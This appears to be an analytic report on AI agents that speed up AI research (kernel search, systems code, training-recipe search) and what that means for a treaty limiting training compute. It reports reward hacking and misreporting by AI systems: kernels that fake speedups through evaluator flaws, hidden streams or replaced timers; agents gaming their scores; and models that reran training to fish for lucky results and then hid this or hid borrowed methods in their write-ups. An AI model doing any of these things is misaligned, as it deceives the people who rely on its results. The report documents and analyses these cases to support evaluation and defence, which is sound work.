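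Shi and colleagues saw the same thing with a training recipe. Between the second and third rounds, their internal test score rose from 0.84 to 0.93, but the public leaderboard score rose only from 0.84 to 0.85. The system then stopped treating a higher internal score as the goal. In the fourth round, the internal score fell to 0.89 and the public one rose to 0.86. The system could correct itself only because it had an outside score to compare with. For a new pre-training recipe, the equivalent check is a larger training run, so proxies reduce the number of larger runs but don't eliminate them.

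Stopping weak runs early also saves compute. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, showed language models the first 20 per cent of 682 real training runs, along with the settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest. On their scale, 0 means no better than repeating the last observed value and 1 means a perfect forecast. On the smooth loss curves of pre-training and fine-tuning, the best model scored 0.66 and a curve-fitting method scored 0.62. On the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, the best model scored 0.43 and curve fitting scored 0.13. No method reliably identified the runs that would fail.

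A pilot used one model's forecasts to choose which run to continue in each group of related runs. The results were close to the best available, with 34 to 43 per cent less training compute than the usual practice of keeping the current leaders. However, this method still requires starting every run. If all 10,000 tests in the worked budget were stopped at 20 per cent, training would take 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, still six times the compute used for the proposals.

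### Predicting results without a test

The treaty's position would change more if a model could predict, without training anything, which recipes work, because prediction requires only inference, which a facility could host. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, using 269 ideas for eight past machine-learning competitions. The models saw the current code, its score and the proposed change, then predicted the new score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction of the change for 82 per cent of the ideas. The R² between its predicted changes and the actual ones was 0.49, where 1 is a perfect straight-line fit and 0 is no linear relationship. On individual tasks it ranged from 0.39 to 0.94.

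Half of the ideas came from prompts asking for a change that would *lower* the score. In a real search every candidate is meant to help, and telling a good idea from a mediocre one is probably harder than telling it from a bad one. The tasks were also small, such as classifying comments or estimating taxi fares, so they are weak evidence about large language models. Smith's agents, running on an older model, did worse at forecasting their own results. Depending on the version of the system, the actual score fell within the predicted range only 32 to 61 per cent of the time, and most of the missed forecasts were too optimistic. The forecasts were no better at the end of a run than at the start.

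Specialised training may make models better at judging research ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) fine-tunes models of only 8 billion weights to pick the better of two ideas. Using such a model after training is inference.

Even moderately accurate predictions can save a lot of training. Suppose a model predicts the gains from the 10,000 recipes in the worked budget with an R² of 0.49, and researchers test only the 1,000 it ranks highest. If the true and predicted gains follow a joint normal distribution, those 1,000 would include nearly 80 of the best 100 recipes. Ranking all 10,000 might double the inference compute, to 8 × 10^19 FLOP, but the test runs would shrink to 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, which 16 H100s could finish in a little over five hours.

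## Faster kernels and systems code

Timing a kernel takes seconds, so an agent searching for faster kernels can measure each candidate instead of predicting its speed. Google and Meta already run kernels that their agents found.

### What makes a kernel fast

An AI chip does arithmetic much faster than it fetches numbers from its main memory. It also has a small, much faster memory next to the arithmetic units. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark from Nvidia, calculate the shortest possible running time of a kernel as

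T = max(operations ÷ peak operations per second, bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

One example, a matrix multiplication followed by an addition, has to move about 126 megabytes of data. Nvidia's B200 chip moves 8 terabytes a second, so this takes about 0.016 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes about 0.06 milliseconds, so it limits how fast the operation can run.

Most kernels fall short of the limit because they move the same data many times. Suppose a chip does 10^15 operations a second and moves 8 terabytes a second. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, with two bytes per number, takes 0.14 milliseconds of arithmetic. If the kernel fetched both numbers from main memory for every multiplication, the fetching would take 34 milliseconds. Tiling avoids this by loading a square block of each matrix into fast memory and using every number in it many times. With blocks 128 numbers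 wide, fetching takes 0.27 milliseconds, and with blocks 256 wide it takes 0.13, slightly less than the arithmetic. The size of fast memory limits how large the blocks can be.

Fusing is the other main technique. A simple network layer might multiply two matrices, add a constant to each result and set negative numbers to zero. Three separate kernels would write intermediate results to main memory twice and read them back twice. A fused kernel does all three steps while the numbers are still in fast memory.

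The best design for a kernel depends on the shapes of the matrices and on the chip, so even experts have to try many versions. According to *KernelEvolve* (2025), which describes Meta's kernel-writing agent, an expert needs two to eight weeks to optimise one kernel for one type of chip. An agent can do the same trial and error faster. It checks each version's output against a slow but correct program and scores the version by its running time.

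### AlphaEvolve's results at Google

In May 2025, Novikov and colleagues reported four gains from AlphaEvolve in Google's own computing.

| Target | Gain | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Tiling rule for a matrix-multiplication kernel in Gemini | 23% faster on average | Rules by human experts |
| Gemini's training as a whole | 1% less time | Training with the old kernel |
| FlashAttention, a kernel for the step in which a transformer relates tokens to one another | Up to 32.5% faster | Code that a compiler had already optimised |
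| Assignment of jobs to machines in data centres | 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute recovered | The rule already in use |

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve found the tiling rule from running times alone, without any description of the hardware. The FlashAttention figure is a best case, so the typical gain may have been much smaller.

The job-assignment result has the strongest evidence. A machine that runs out of memory can't accept more jobs, even if half its processors are idle. Assigning jobs to avoid this is a version of the bin-packing problem with two kinds of space, and AlphaEvolve wrote a short formula for ranking the machines that could take each job. Google tested the formula on recent workloads that the search had not used, then deployed it everywhere and measured the same gain in operation. The gain comes from fitting many different jobs together,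 so a group of 16 chips doing a single training run has no such idle capacity to recover.

Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, finds the infrastructure gains impressive but says Google has published too little for outsiders to evaluate them in depth.

In an update a year later, Novikov and colleagues described AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing Google's next AI chips, which include a circuit it proposed. It had also taken two days, instead of months, to find better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache. In Google's Spanner database, it reduced the extra data written to storage by 20 per cent. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, which would be the most useful figure for judging an agreement. Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers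 in July 2026, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (2025).

### From a faster kernel to a faster training run

A 23 per cent faster kernel shortened Gemini's training by only 1 per cent because training involves much else besides that kernel. Amdahl's law, a standard rule in computing, gives the relationship. If a kernel takes up a fraction f of the running time and becomes s times as fast, then, as a share of the old time,

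new time = 1 − f + f/s

For Gemini, the new time is 0.99 and s is 1.23. Solving for f gives 0.01 ÷ (1 − 1/1.23), or 0.053, so the kernel took about 5 per cent of training time. (If Google meant that the kernel's running time fell by 23 per cent, f is about 4 per cent.) An infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5 per cent. A 1 per cent saving would end a two-year training run on the draft agreement's 16 unmonitored H100s about a week early.

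The table shows how much of the total running time a faster kernel saves.

| Kernel's share of running time | 1.23 times as fast | Twice as fast | 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 3.7% | 10% | 18% |
| 60% | 11% | 30% | 54% |

Doubling the speed of a kernel that takes up 60 per cent of the running time saves more time than a tenfold speedup of one that takes up 20 per cent. The effect of a faster kernel on training is therefore hard to judge without knowing the kernel's share of the running time. Some newer tests account for this, such as the benchmark in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026), which draws its problems from records of real use and weights each kernel by its share of running time.

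The formula can also be used to assess claims about whole systems. To double its training speed, Klarna must have sped up code that accounted for more than half of the running time. That is easiest when the code has had little tuning. Gemini's developers had already tuned theirs, so their 1 per cent improvement is probably a better guide to what a single kernel search can add at a leading company. Klarna's result is probably a better guide to what a less experienced developer can gain.

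### *Barbarians at the Gate*

Systems code, the software that allocates machines, memory and data, also helps keep AI chips busy. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of search to it, using OpenEvolve on 11 tasks. Each search took at most 12 hours and cost at most $20, though students first spent a few hours to a few days setting it up.

The largest speedup was in balancing mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. Popular experts overload their chips, so a program has to copy and rearrange them as demand shifts. DeepSeek's public program took 540 milliseconds to work out a new arrangement, and an unpublished one from a frontier lab took 19.6 milliseconds. The evolved program took 3.7 milliseconds and balanced the load equally well. Much of its advantage over DeepSeek's program came from replacing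 a slow Python loop with operations on whole arrays, a standard trick. The search also found the zigzag assignment pattern used in the unpublished program, which the model writing the code is unlikely to have seen. The paper reports a fivefold gain over the frontier lab's program in its main text but a twofold gain in its summary table. Both figures cover only the time spent planning the arrangement, which is a small part of running the model.

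Another task was to finish a job before a deadline using spot instances, spare cloud machines that cost 60 to 90 per cent less but can disappear at any moment. When the job is behind schedule, the best published rule takes any spot machine it can get, and so wastes time restarting on machines that soon disappear. The evolved rule waits for a more stable machine if there is time to spare. It increased savings by 7 per cent on average and by up to 16.7 per cent. In a version with several cloud regions, the evolved rule cut costs by 26 per cent compared with the researchers' own adaptation of the single-region rule, since there was no published rule for several regions.

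For databases that send every row of a table to a language model, the search looked for a row and column order that lets the model reuse earlier computation. The evolved program allowed about as much reuse as the published one and ran three times as fast (3.9 times in the summary table).

The fourth case was ordering database transactions so that they don't compete for the same data. Under the original constraints, OpenEvolve only reproduced the best published method, which the model had probably seen in training. Without those constraints, it found schedules 34 per cent shorter than that method's, though the summary table gives 20 per cent. Part of this gain comes from the easier problem, since the evolved method could take much longer and was given every transaction in advance, while the published one has to work quickly and with incomplete information.

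Results on the other six tasks ranged from a model-placement method 18.5 per cent cheaper than the published one to a compression method that made a language model's predictions 14.2 per cent worse. Cheng and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound because different students ran the searches with little tuning. At least five of the 11 tasks concern running language models more efficiently. At an inference-only facility, such gains would let the same chips do more research.

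### KernelBench and its successors

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench* is the most widely used test of how well models write kernels. It has 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short chains of operations and 50 complete networks. The model receives a working program in PyTorch, the standard library for neural networks, and has to replace parts of it with faster kernels. In early 2025, the best models without feedback matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20 per cent of the tasks.

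Companies now report much better results for their own agents. Meta's agent produced correct kernels for all 250 tasks, according to *KernelEvolve*. On Meta's ad-ranking models, the agent's kernels ran up to 17 times as fast as the PyTorch versions and took hours instead of weeks to develop.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found less impressive results with a stricter test, *KernelBench-Verified*. They corrected the original benchmark's slow baseline and added hidden correctness tests. They gave seven models five independent attempts at each task and kept the fastest correct kernel. In the table, an average speed of 1 means as fast as PyTorch.

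| Model, tested in May 2026 | Tasks solved correctly | Tasks faster than PyTorch | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 53.0% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.7% | 51.4% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.9% | 39.7% | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 42.1% | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.3% | 40.5% | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8% | 42.9% | 0.48 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.5% | 40.9% | 0.47 |

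The averages understate how useful the models are. A developer can keep the PyTorch version wherever the new kernel is slower, so failures waste only the time spent on testing. The models also could not time their kernels and revise them, as a research agent does. The results also depend on the number format. In BF16, a 16-bit format common in current language models, GPT-5.5's kernels for the chains of operations ran 1.63 times as fast as PyTorch. However, Zhang and colleagues did not compare the kernels with PyTorch's compiler, which fuses operations automatically and would have been harder to beat.

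KernelBench's tasks are also dated. *FastKernels* (2026) points out that they draw on older networks such as AlexNet and VGG. Lin and colleagues took their 235 problems from 124 current models. Only 46 of those problems involve the backward pass, which calculates the corrections to the weights and is needed only in training. Zhang and colleagues did not test training. So the evidence that agents can speed up inference is much better than the evidence that they can speed up training, although both use the forward pass.

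Improvements are smaller on problems that others have already worked on extensively. *Aster* (2026) describes an agent that optimised a kernel used in predicting protein structures. On an H100, it reduced the running time to 1,114 microseconds, 4 per cent less than the 1,161 achieved by TTT-Discover, the system that trains its model during the search. The agent's developers had to repeat their search because the first one used a different software setup, which made the times hard to compare.

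### How speedups turn out to be false

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced an agent called the AI CUDA Engineer and said the agent's kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch. Within days, outside programmers found that some of the kernels were not doing the calculation. The agent had found a flaw in how the evaluator handled memory that let these kernels pass the correctness check anyway. Sakana acknowledged the reward hacking and withdrew the claims.

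A correct kernel can also show a misleading speedup. KernelBench originally ran its PyTorch baseline in a mode that doesn't use the chip's Tensor Cores, which are fast units for matrix multiplication. One line of code turns them on, with little loss of accuracy. A kernel that merely called Nvidia's standard library with the Tensor Cores on would therefore look like a major improvement. When Zhang and colleagues turned them on for the baseline as well, GPT-5.5's average speedup on the chains of operations fell from 1.67 to 0.88. Hidden tests lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85.

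The hidden tests made a bigger difference on single operations. In one task, the operation was ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The standard test used only positive inputs. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that detected the shape of the test data and returned the input untouched, for an apparent speedup of 374 times. The hidden tests repeat each check with the inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1, and the negative inputs exposed most of the cheating.

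Two correct kernels rarely agree to the last digit, because adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding, so evaluators have to accept small differences. If they accept too much, a kernel can do a 32-bit task in 16-bit arithmetic, convert the result at the end and still pass. Lin and colleagues set the tolerance for each problem by running the reference program many times on random inputs, measuring how much its results vary and adding a margin of 25 per cent.

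The researchers also flagged 14.5 per cent of their own agent's submissions for reward hacking and built checks against the methods they saw.

| What the kernel does | Check |
|---|---|
| Runs the calculation on a second thread or stream that the timer doesn't cover | Count the threads and forbid extra streams |
| Stores the answer during the correctness test and returns it in the timed runs | Use fresh inputs and new memory addresses for every run |
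| Returns a placeholder that computes its value only during the correctness check | Accept only ordinary arrays |
| Replaces the function that measures time | Compare the function's memory address before and after |
| Calculates in lower precision | Tighten the tolerance |

A second model also reads the code for tricks that the automatic checks miss, and a person reviews any kernel before it becomes a new baseline. Some of these checks also rule out legitimate speedups, as the ban on extra streams does.

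Keeping the agent away from the measurement is safer. In AMD's *AgentKernelArena*, the agent changes only the kernel, and separate software does all the timing. The agent in *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a project on Huawei's Ascend chips, can read the accuracy test but not edit it.

Few false results get through good checks. Zhang and colleagues had two models inspect the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch after their corrections, then reviewed the suspicious ones by hand and found only four cases of cheating. Reward hacking matters more to people who estimate progress from published speedups than to people who use the kernels, because a developer who puts a fake kernel into a training run will usually notice that the results are wrong.

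### Chip generations and the hardware limit

A kernel tuned for one chip often runs badly on another, or not at all. Meta uses chips from Nvidia and AMD as well as its own, and *KernelEvolve* explains why optimisations don't carry over between them. Their memories differ in size and speed, so the best tiles differ too, and each chip has its own programming tools. A new generation from the same maker can be just as disruptive. Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100, added hardware for moving blocks of data in the background, and kernels must be restructured to benefit from it. A new generation arrives every 12 to 18 months and makes many earlier optimisations obsolete.

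Agents make it easier to rewrite kernels for new chips. *CAKE* (2026) describes an agent that rewrote a Hopper kernel for Blackwell, the next generation. After producing a first correct version, it made the kernel about 14 per cent faster on average across five problem sizes. *SLAI T-Rex* reports that better tiling alone cut the time for common matrix multiplications on Huawei's Ascend chips by 6.55 per cent. People with different chips may be unable to use a leaked kernel, but they can repeat the search on their own hardware. If an agreement also slowed the arrival of new chips, each optimisation would stay useful for longer.

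There would also be less and less left to gain, because no kernel can beat the limit set by the chip's arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. Lin and colleagues score kernels by how close they come to it:

S = (B − L) / ((K − L) + (B − L))

Here K is the kernel's running time, B is the baseline's and L is the theoretical limit. A kernel as slow as the baseline scores 0.5, and one at the limit scores 1. Their agent's median score was 0.732, so it closed about 63 per cent of the gap between the baseline and the limit. If the baseline takes 100 microseconds and the limit is 50, a kernel with this score takes about 68, and further work could make it at most 1.37 times as fast.

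Across the benchmark, a kernel's speedup over PyTorch was almost unrelated to how close it came to the calculated hardware limit. A kernel ten times as fast as PyTorch could still be more than ten times slower than the hardware allows. The calculated limit is approximate. The real limit can be lower because chips slow down when they get hot or reach their power cap, and a kernel that exploits patterns in the data, such as repeated values, might beat the calculated limit.

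The hardware limit restricts how much faster kernels could matter for the draft agreement. The two-year estimate for a run of 10^24 FLOP already assumes a low-precision number format and half of peak speed, so perfect software could at best halve the time. Real software would gain less, since chips also spend time waiting for one another and for data. Even a doubling in speed would be less than the threefold gain the drafters attribute to one year of better methods. To get more than a factor of two from the same chips, a developer has to reduce the number of operations that training needs or use an even less precise number format.

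## Better training recipes

Better training recipes, unlike faster kernels, make a limit measured in FLOP less effective. Agents can already improve recipes that people have tuned only lightly. There is much less evidence that they can invent training methods as good as the ones human researchers publish, and few people have tested the agents' recipes on much larger models.

### Autoresearch

Karpathy's autoresearch is about the simplest recipe search possible. A person writes a page of instructions. The agent may change anything in one training script, including the architecture, the optimiser and the batch size (how much text the model processes before each adjustment of its weights). A separate program, which the agent has to leave alone, prepares the data and measures the results. The loop has four steps:

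1. The agent reads the instructions and the current script, then makes a change, such as raising the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the weights.
2. The script trains a small language model for five minutes.
3. The measuring program tests how well the model predicts text it has not seen. A lower score means better predictions.
4. If the score has fallen, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the old script and tries something else.

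One chip gets through about 12 attempts an hour. The agent follows a single line of changes and keeps no archive of alternatives.

The fixed time limit allows a fair comparison between very different scripts, but it also affects which ones score best. A change can lower the score by helping the model learn more from each token or by processing more tokens in five minutes, and the second kind of gain depends on the chip. The limit also favours recipes that improve the model quickly at the start over ones that would produce a better model after a day.

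In one trial, the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that shortened training, according to Fortune (2026). Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger but still fairly small model, which trained 11 per cent faster. Under the assumptions of the worked budget above, 700 experiments take about 8.4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 1 per cent of the draft agreement's reporting threshold. The gain is also modest, since tripling A would take about ten such gains, compounded.

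### Twelve weeks at Amazon

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop with much more expensive experiments, more than 220 of them, on two book recommendation systems. One system represents each book as a list of 128 numbers, placing books bought by the same customers close together. Its score is how often a customer's next purchase is among the six nearest books.

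| Source of the recipe | Best score | Relative to engineers' recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers, four weeks of work | 3.79% | 1.00 |
| Agent changing only settings and architecture | 3.73% | 0.98 |
| Agent rewriting the whole script | 4.17% | 1.10 |
| The same, plus an agent that repairs code before it runs | 5.48% | 1.45 |
| The same, plus an agent that suggests a new direction when progress stalls | 6.90% | 1.82 |

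Adjusting settings did not beat the engineers' result, but rewriting the script did. The extra agents seem to have helped further, though they joined one after another, so the later results also reflect more experiments. The most useful suggestion was that the problem was the model's input, not the model. The agent then described each book by the books people buy alongside it, and by the books bought alongside those, which raised the score from 5.48 to 5.98 per cent in three attempts.

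The 6.90 per cent figure comes from the most favourable evaluation date. The average across 11 dates was 6.18 per cent, which is still a large gain at 1.63 times the engineers' result.

The agents wasted a lot of computing time. Each experiment on this system took 9 to 19 hours, and 18 per cent failed for technical reasons such as running out of memory. On the other system, which sorts books into groups, the agent tried training for 100 passes through the data at least six times, although its instructions said this had failed before. It also found that it could raise its score by shrinking the groups until many contained a single book, and a person had to add a rule against this.

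These results are hard to translate into A because the systems are not language models, and finding more of the right books does not measure compute saved. The product of four weeks of engineering is also much easier to beat than a recipe that a frontier company has refined for years. Chandran and colleagues had not yet tested the improvements on real customers. Still, the results show that agents can run expensive training experiments for weeks and improve on a competent first attempt by people.

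### Post-training a model of 30 billion weights

The search by Shi and colleagues, with weeks of training per test, is closer to the work of an AI company. They entered the Nemotron-Reasoning Challenge, an Nvidia contest in which entrants try to improve the same language model's answers to logic puzzles. On 1 June 2026, the agents' model ranked eighth of about 4,000 entries. It scored 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry and 0.80 for the starting recipe.

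People first prepared and checked a working set of training code. In each round, eight identical agents each took a fresh copy of it. One ran the code unchanged to measure random variation, and the other seven tried different kinds of change. The agents kept no memory between rounds, but a supervising agent read all the results and rewrote the instructions for the next round. An earlier version of this setup, with separate agents for data, training and testing, had failed because unplanned differences built up as the agents continued from one another's half-finished work.

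The improvements were ordinary ones that a skilled human competitor would have tried. In the first round, they came from changes to the training schedule and similar settings. In the last round, they came from rebalancing the kinds of puzzle in the training data and choosing better among the versions of the model saved during training.

The leaderboard score is a weaker test than it looks, because the system used the leaderboard after every round to choose its next experiments. The score also comes from a single campaign on one base model. Shi and colleagues have since used the system to post-train models of 120 billion and 550 billion weights, so the loop runs at that size, but they had no human result for comparison.

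### Rewriting the optimiser during a run

Most searches look for a recipe that stays the same throughout training. *Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang et al., 2026) instead puts an agent inside the training run. Its system, OPAL, uses Claude Opus 5.5 to monitor training and rewrite the code that updates each group of weights. If the model's error jumps, for example, the agent can change the update rule to bring it down. The agent starts each run without experience from earlier ones.

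Bai and colleagues' main test of OPAL used a language model with 162 million weights, for which competitors in a public contest had already tuned many recipes. They then tested OPAL in settings that had no tuned recipe, using Chinese, Thai or Kyrgyz text, or a quarter of the usual batch size. In each setting, OPAL matched or beat the best of five recipes from the contest.

A test on Amharic gives a better idea of where the gains come from. The score is the number of bits needed to encode a sentence using the model's predictions, so lower is better.

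| Recipe | Bits per sentence |
|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 83.48 |
| OPAL, starting from the standard recipe | 81.11 |
| Standard recipe with the best learning rate from a series of trials | 80.89 |
| OPAL, starting from that tuned recipe | 80.73 |

On Amharic, tuning the learning rate gained 2.59 bits. OPAL gained 2.37 bits in a single training run, but only another 0.16 when it started from the tuned recipe. The agent was therefore mostly a substitute for ordinary tuning, though a good one because it needed one training run instead of several.

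OPAL also beat the official recipes for two image generators. It reduced a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images from 2.18 to 1.83 for one and from 3.39 to 3.19 for the other. Bai and colleagues note that researchers in this field rarely tune the optimiser, so some easy improvement probably remained. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes a more ambitious agent that can also change the data, the objective or the architecture during training.

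Agents like these would be useful to someone who can afford only one training run. They could also easily get around a ban on training inside monitored facilities. The language model could run in such a facility, receive a short summary of the training and send back code, while the training happened on other chips. If a run needed inspectors' approval, developers could not submit the optimiser beforehand because the agent would not have written it yet. The inspectors would have to forbid the technique or approve it without seeing the optimiser.

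### Tuning a recipe and inventing a method

Tuning means choosing better settings for an existing algorithm, such as the learning rate, batch size or length of training. Inventing a method means changing how the model learns, for example with a new objective or update rule. Either can take a large edit or only a few lines of code.

AI4AI-Bench, a benchmark from Einsia AI's Navers Lab, measures how often agents go beyond tuning. According to 机器之心's Chinese-language report *最强AI改进自己仅得0.16分?* (2026), an agent gets four hours and one chip to improve the code of a real AI research project. The testers keep only the agent's source code, run it from scratch for up to 12 hours, and score the result with a test the agent never saw. The original code scores 0.1 and the theoretical best is 1. The benchmark covers ten projects and 29 combinations of model, software and reasoning effort.

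| What the agent changed | Submissions | Average score | Progress from original code to theoretical best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only how the training runs | 141 | 0.126 | 3% |
| How the model learns | 122 | 0.226 | 14% |

With more inference, agents more often changed how the model learns. At the lowest reasoning effort, 8 per cent of submissions made such a change, compared with 64 per cent at the highest. From the lowest effort to the highest, the number of tokens written rose from 11,000 to 109,000, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

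It is less clear that changing the algorithm caused the higher scores. At the highest effort, agents typically ran 16 tests instead of 4, which would also help with tuning. Several agents got perfect scores on one of the ten projects, which could raise an average considerably. An agent can also change how a model learns by borrowing a published technique, so the 122 submissions can't all be counted as inventions.

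Companies' accounts of AI that trains AI can leave it unclear whether the AI found a new training method or applied existing ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol, working from a brief prompt, chose the settings, selected the chips and ran the post-training script. This is substantial engineering, but none of these steps requires a new method.

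Tuning can nevertheless be very valuable. DeepMind saved a lot of compute by rebalancing model size and data, without a new learning algorithm. But finding the right balance took training runs at many sizes, and a five-minute test at one size would have missed it.

### InnovationEval

The most direct test of invention is InnovationEval, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It hides a recent human discovery from an agent and asks the agent for something equally good. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) as the hidden discovery. SDPO is a post-training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

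They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and neither had access to the internet. Each had to think of a post-training method, implement it, test it against a strong existing baseline and write up the results. It did not have to rediscover SDPO itself. The result is the share of SDPO's gain that the agent's method achieved:

share = (agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score)

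On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of Sol's, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Even this gain seems to have come from existing methods that Sol had access to. Owen's full report of the same title (2026) puts Fable 5 at 2 per cent, which is hardly an improvement.

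Both models made their results look better by repeatedly running almost the same training. Training involves chance, so some runs of a useless method will score well. If repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average, and the best of 100 about 2.5 points. The models' notes show that they understood this. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained. Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left its reruns out.

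The write-ups also described the supposed innovations at length without making clear how little they contributed or how much they drew on earlier work. Anyone using such an agent would have to check each claimed discovery, often by training more models. These checks would be a real burden on the compute and skilled staff of a small group hoping to get around a treaty.

Newer models, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, came out before Epoch had finished. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly reimplementing SDPO. It did not acknowledge this, although it had searched the code it was given for the method's name. Fable 5.1 also tried SDPO but gave up after several bad results. No model matched the published result, not even Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the text of the paper, so the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

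The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark (2025) had found the same weakness a year earlier. It tests whether agents can reproduce known improvements to NanoGPT, a small program for training models of about GPT-2's size. According to Shi and colleagues, leading agents struggled even with detailed hints. OPAL's results, on a contest with the same family of models, suggest that agents have since become more useful in this area, although adapting an optimiser to a new language is a different task from reproducing a known improvement.

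InnovationEval is a hard test, because SDPO is a published success that most human projects with the same budget would probably fail to match too. It also uses only one hidden method. The result is good evidence that a mid-2026 agent could not reliably produce a discovery of this quality for a few thousand dollars. It is weaker evidence about what thousands of attempts would produce, since a developer needs only one to succeed.

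The draft agreement would have done little to prevent these experiments. If the GPUs were H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed, all the runs together would have used about 4.3 × 10^21 FLOP over 3,000 GPU-hours. That is less than half the reporting threshold, and the 16 unmonitored H100s could do that much computation in eight days. The agents failed because of the quality of their research, which is improving, not because they ran out of compute.

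### Research without a score

InnovationEval gave the agents a number to improve. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, instead tested agents on questions where no automatic test can tell whether an answer is good. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference and gave frontier agents six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer them. The papers' authors then judged the agents' work.

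The agents did all of the engineering without help but made little progress on the research questions, and the authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a general rule, and authors may judge answers that differ from their own harshly. Even so, the combination of good engineering and poor research matches what Owen and Bye found.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that benchmarks make agents look too capable because they consist of narrow tasks with easily verified answers. This is a fair warning about forecasts of fully automated AI research, but it is less reassuring about training recipes, because much of the work on them is also narrow and easily verified. An agent searching for a better recipe can score each change by the model's error on unseen text, without anyone judging whether the idea behind the change is interesting.

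### Transfer to other data and larger models

A recipe that does best in a small test may suit only that test's data, model size, chip or time limit. If most of the agents' recipes are this specific, they add little to A.

A training recipe that wins on one dataset may not be the best choice for others. In the OPAL study, contest recipes that had won on one dataset at best tied with an optimiser that adapted itself to the new languages. The standard recipe for Amharic, which was meant for 350 languages, scored about 3 per cent worse than the same recipe with a better learning rate. People wrote those recipes, so the problem isn't unique to agents, but agents make it worse because they can try hundreds of changes against one test in a weekend.

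Some of the agents' improvements also work outside the setting where they were found. The 20 changes Karpathy's agent found also worked on a larger model. At Amazon, Chandran and colleagues retested the main design choices in their book-grouping system on a larger dataset. The best score was 0.692, almost the same as the 0.691 on the smaller dataset and about twice the score of the engineers' version.

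*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides more thorough evidence. The agents in this study looked for post-training methods that reduce measurable faults, such as deception or telling users what they want to hear. Each experiment trained a model for about 30 minutes on one H200. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in longer test conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

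These recipes can work outside the setting where the agent found them, so the strong form of the objection is wrong. It is less clear whether they still work at much larger scales. A model 4.7 times as large is a small step, given that the draft agreement's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is about ten million times the compute used in a five-minute test (about 10^17 FLOP). Chen and colleagues also studied changes to a model's behaviour after pre-training, which may carry over more easily than savings in pre-training itself.

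A convincing transfer test would fix the recipe in advance and give it to people who took no part in the search. They would train new models from scratch, as AI4AI-Bench does, on data the agent had never used. They would tune the old recipe as much as the new one, because an untuned baseline would have made OPAL's contribution on Amharic look much larger than it was. They would also repeat every run several times and report the average, which removes the benefit of selecting lucky results.

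Most importantly, they would test several sizes and measure the compute saved at each:

G(C) = B(L) / C

Here L is the error that the new recipe reaches with C FLOP of training, and B(L) is the compute that the old recipe needs to reach the same error. Suppose the results look like this:

| Compute with the new recipe (FLOP) | Compute with the old recipe for the same error (FLOP) | G |
|---|---|---|
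| 10^19 | 1.5 × 10^19 | 1.50 |
| 10^20 | 1.3 × 10^20 | 1.30 |
| 10^21 | 1.15 × 10^21 | 1.15 |

A test at only the smallest size would show a gain of 50 per cent, but the trend suggests that the gain disappears by about 10^22 FLOP. A recipe with a steady G of 1.2 would look worse in that test but be worth far more in a large run.

OpenRSI, an open research project with partners at several American universities, is preparing a benchmark with some of these features. Agents will try to improve a pre-training recipe for models with 550 million to about 2.5 billion weights, and their score will depend on how much they beat the human recipe they start from. One attempt takes 18,432 H100-hours, or 48 days on 16 chips.

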